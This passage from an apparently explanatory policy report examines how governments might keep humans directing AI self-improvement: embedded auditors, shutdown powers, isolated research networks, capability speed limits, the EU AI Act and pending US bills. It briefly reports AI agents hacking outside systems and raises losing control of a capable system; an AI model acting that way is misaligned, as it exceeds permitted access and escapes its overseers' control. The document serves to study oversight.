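Ginns and colleagues tested the structure on paper against five hypothetical incidents, each based on behaviour that AI systems have shown in experiments. It would have stopped three before they took effect. Because the same organisation designed the structure and the test, the results are more useful for finding gaps than for estimating how often the structure would work. No company has put the structure into practice, and an AI system could behave in ways that none of the five incidents covers.

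### What Chan and colleagues recommend

An external panel or a licence needs a law behind it to make companies accept decisions they dislike. The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues is written for governments and covers all three questions, about evidence, authority and speed.

To see the evidence, governments would place auditors inside frontier AI companies and require the companies to report how far AI has automated research, how fast AI is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and whether they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. The last indicator bears most directly on human direction, because people may approve every large training run but still be choosing from a list that an AI system drew up.

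Auditors who stay inside a company would avoid some of the problems METR had. They could notice a change when it happened instead of reconstructing it afterwards. If they had a legal duty to report to a regulator, they could give commercially sensitive evidence to someone with the power to act on it without revealing it to competitors. But they might become too friendly with the staff they work alongside, so a government would probably need to rotate them.

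Chan and colleagues want governments to monitor high-stakes experiments and develop the ability to shut down dangerous ones. They also suggest setting concrete safety requirements for continued development and requiring automated research to take place in secure environments, such as networks with no connection to the outside world. Secure environments would make a break-in like the Hugging Face incident harder, but they would not prevent a flawed change from entering the next model.

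The proposed speed limit on capabilities would deal with timing directly by giving reviewers a predictable amount of new work, but it would be hard to write. If the limit is 12 points a year on a combined benchmark score, a company that trains a model that gains 10 points has used ten months' allowance in one step. If the limit applies at release, the company can still use the model internally to develop the next one. If it applies to training, the company may not know that it has broken the limit until training is over.

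Companies could also hold down a score by leaving some abilities untested. METR found that estimates of the pace vary widely with the method. A regulator would probably do better to limit something it can measure in advance, such as the computing power for a training run, and use capability scores to adjust the limit. Better algorithms would gradually make any fixed limit on computing power less effective.

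Chan and colleagues also want governments to give citizens and public bodies the means to detect and contest harmful uses of AI, and to write emergency plans for incidents such as losing control of a very capable system. These measures could make mistakes in decisions about AI development easier to survive, but they wouldn't keep those decisions with people.

### Laws in Europe and the United States

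The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). But keeping a model off the European market wouldn't stop a company from using it for research elsewhere.

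It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble adds that the duties don't apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that a model working on its successor is doing research, but the Commission could reply that the work is essential to the company's next product.

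The European Commission has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models after agents hacked outside systems, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The article also reported that some lawyers thought the research exemption put such testing beyond the law. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Even if a case succeeded, the decision would come long after the agents had acted.

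In early December, the US Congress had three major proposals before it, none of which was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in how early the government would get involved.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | Reach over models used only inside a company |
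|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Depends on whether evaluations and blocking apply before release |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Limited, because the approval comes at release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | The strongest, because evaluators would be present during development |

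Approval at release suits dangers that arise when customers use a model, such as help with weapons. It is late for self-improvement, because by then the model may have spent months writing code and training data for the next one. If the government refused approval, the company would still have whatever the model had helped it build. The SAFE AI Act is the closest of the three to what Chan and colleagues recommend, and with one Republican backer it may be the hardest to pass.

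None of the proposals would override stronger state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The state can see a company's conclusions, much as the public can see Anthropic's risk reports, but the law doesn't give it the power to approve or refuse a successor model.

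Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Anthropic, by comparison, reworded its own threshold three times in less than five months. Congress could shorten the wait by starting with the measures on independent evaluators, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to give such evaluators the same access as employees.
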